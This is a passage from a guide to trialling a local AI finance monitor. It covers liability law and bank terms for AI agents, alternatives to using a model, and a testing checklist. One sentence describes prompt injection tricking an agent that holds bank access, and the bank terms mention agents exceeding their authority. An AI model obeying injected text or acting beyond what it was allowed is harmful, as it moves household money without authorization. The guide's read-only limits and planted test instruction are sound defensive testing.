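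*Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), counts a card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer as an access device. A banking password seems to fit, so a household that gives its password to an agent could have trouble getting its money back, even if the agent ignored instructions. However, the definition refers to a "person", and it isn't clear how that applies to software running on the customer's own computer.

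The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that someone whom a criminal tricks into sharing account details hasn't "furnished" an access device, so the resulting transfers still count as unauthorized. That answer doesn't cover prompt injection attacks, in which the criminal tricks the agent after the customer has deliberately given it access.

Banks are now trying to use their contracts to settle who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its online agreement in November. If a customer gives a third-party agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized by the customer. The same applies if the login leaks from the agent to someone else. The customer is also responsible when the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Wells Fargo has also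 told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026).

Citi's definition covers any software that acts on the customer's behalf, except Citi's own tools, so it probably includes a homemade harness. A monitor that reads an export file never logs in, so these terms shouldn't apply to it. Giving an agent the password can also break a bank's terms of service, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

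A contract can't always override consumer law, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of the existing rules. Albu reports that regulators also think the law may need clarification. Until the law is clearer, a US household should plan on bearing any loss itself. A household that has already given an agent a login should change the password and tell the bank in writing that the agent no longer has permission.

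Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment provider must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorize, but not if the customer was grossly negligent with their login details. A bank could argue that giving those details to an experimental agent was grossly negligent. A household in the EU or the UK should ask its bank before giving any program more than read-only access.

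### When another tool is the better choice

The first alternative to try is the same harness with the model switched off. Ordinary code already handles the totals, duplicates and unpaid bills, and it can also detect price rises. In the example household, that leaves about 32 unfamiliar transactions a month, or roughly one a day, for someone to categorize by hand. If the rule-based version passes the planted tests and the user doesn't mind categorizing these, the model adds risk and very little benefit.

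A small model is worth having when there is a lot of messy text, but it should still beat the rule-based version on the same three months of data, taking into account the time the user spends on false alarms.

A larger hosted model suits occasional difficult questions, such as what an unusual clause in an insurance policy means. The user can remove names and account numbers and send only the relevant page. It is less suitable for constant monitoring. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man whose hosted agent found him $50 while clearing out old emails, but also explains that such agents work better with more personal data. A household that chose a local model for privacy would lose that main benefit by sharing this data with a hosted agent. Hosted models also make arithmetic mistakes, so their totals need the same checks.

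Some decisions call for a professional, such as taking out a mortgage, investing retirement savings, dealing with debts the household can't repay, and settling complicated tax questions. The amounts are large, mistakes can take years to appear, and the right answer depends on facts that aren't in a ledger. In CBS News' *Using AI for financial advice?*, business analyst Jill Schlesinger recommends AI for general education, such as learning to read a pay stub, but finds it "kind of scary" to rely on for a big decision. Finance professor Andrew Lo told Woods that language models don't yet "have our back". Both were talking about AI models in general, and a small local model is even less suited to these decisions. The monitor can still help by preparing accurate totals for the meeting with the professional.

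### Checklist

Before the trial:

- Write down the decisions the monitor will influence, with the cost of a mistake and how soon someone would notice it.
- Try the same job with ordinary rules and no model.
- Give the model read-only tools and no bank login.
- Turn off hosted fallbacks and automatic updates.
- Save the exact model file, instructions and settings.

During the trial:

- Replay three past months against an answer key written in advance.
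- Plant a duplicate charge, a missed bill, a price rise and a harmless test instruction.
- Interrupt each tool and overfill the context window.
- Run each planted test about 14 times.
- Divide 36 by the number of error-free months to find how many errors a year are still possible.

Before allowing payments:

- Use automatic payments for regular bills wherever possible.
- Set limits on payees and amounts, and keep the money in a separate account.
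- Read the bank's terms on AI agents and assume that the household will bear any loss.
- Test whether the person who approves payments notices a wrong one.

In everyday use:

- Look for the daily message, and investigate if it doesn't arrive.
- Confirm that the transaction counts and balances agree with the bank's.
- Review the model's categories and run an alert drill every month.
- Keep the bank's own alerts switched on.
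- Check the bank's app before any decision that would be expensive to reverse.
- Repeat the trial after any change to the model, quantization, instructions or software.
- Go back to reporting only after a missed bill or a wrong payment.
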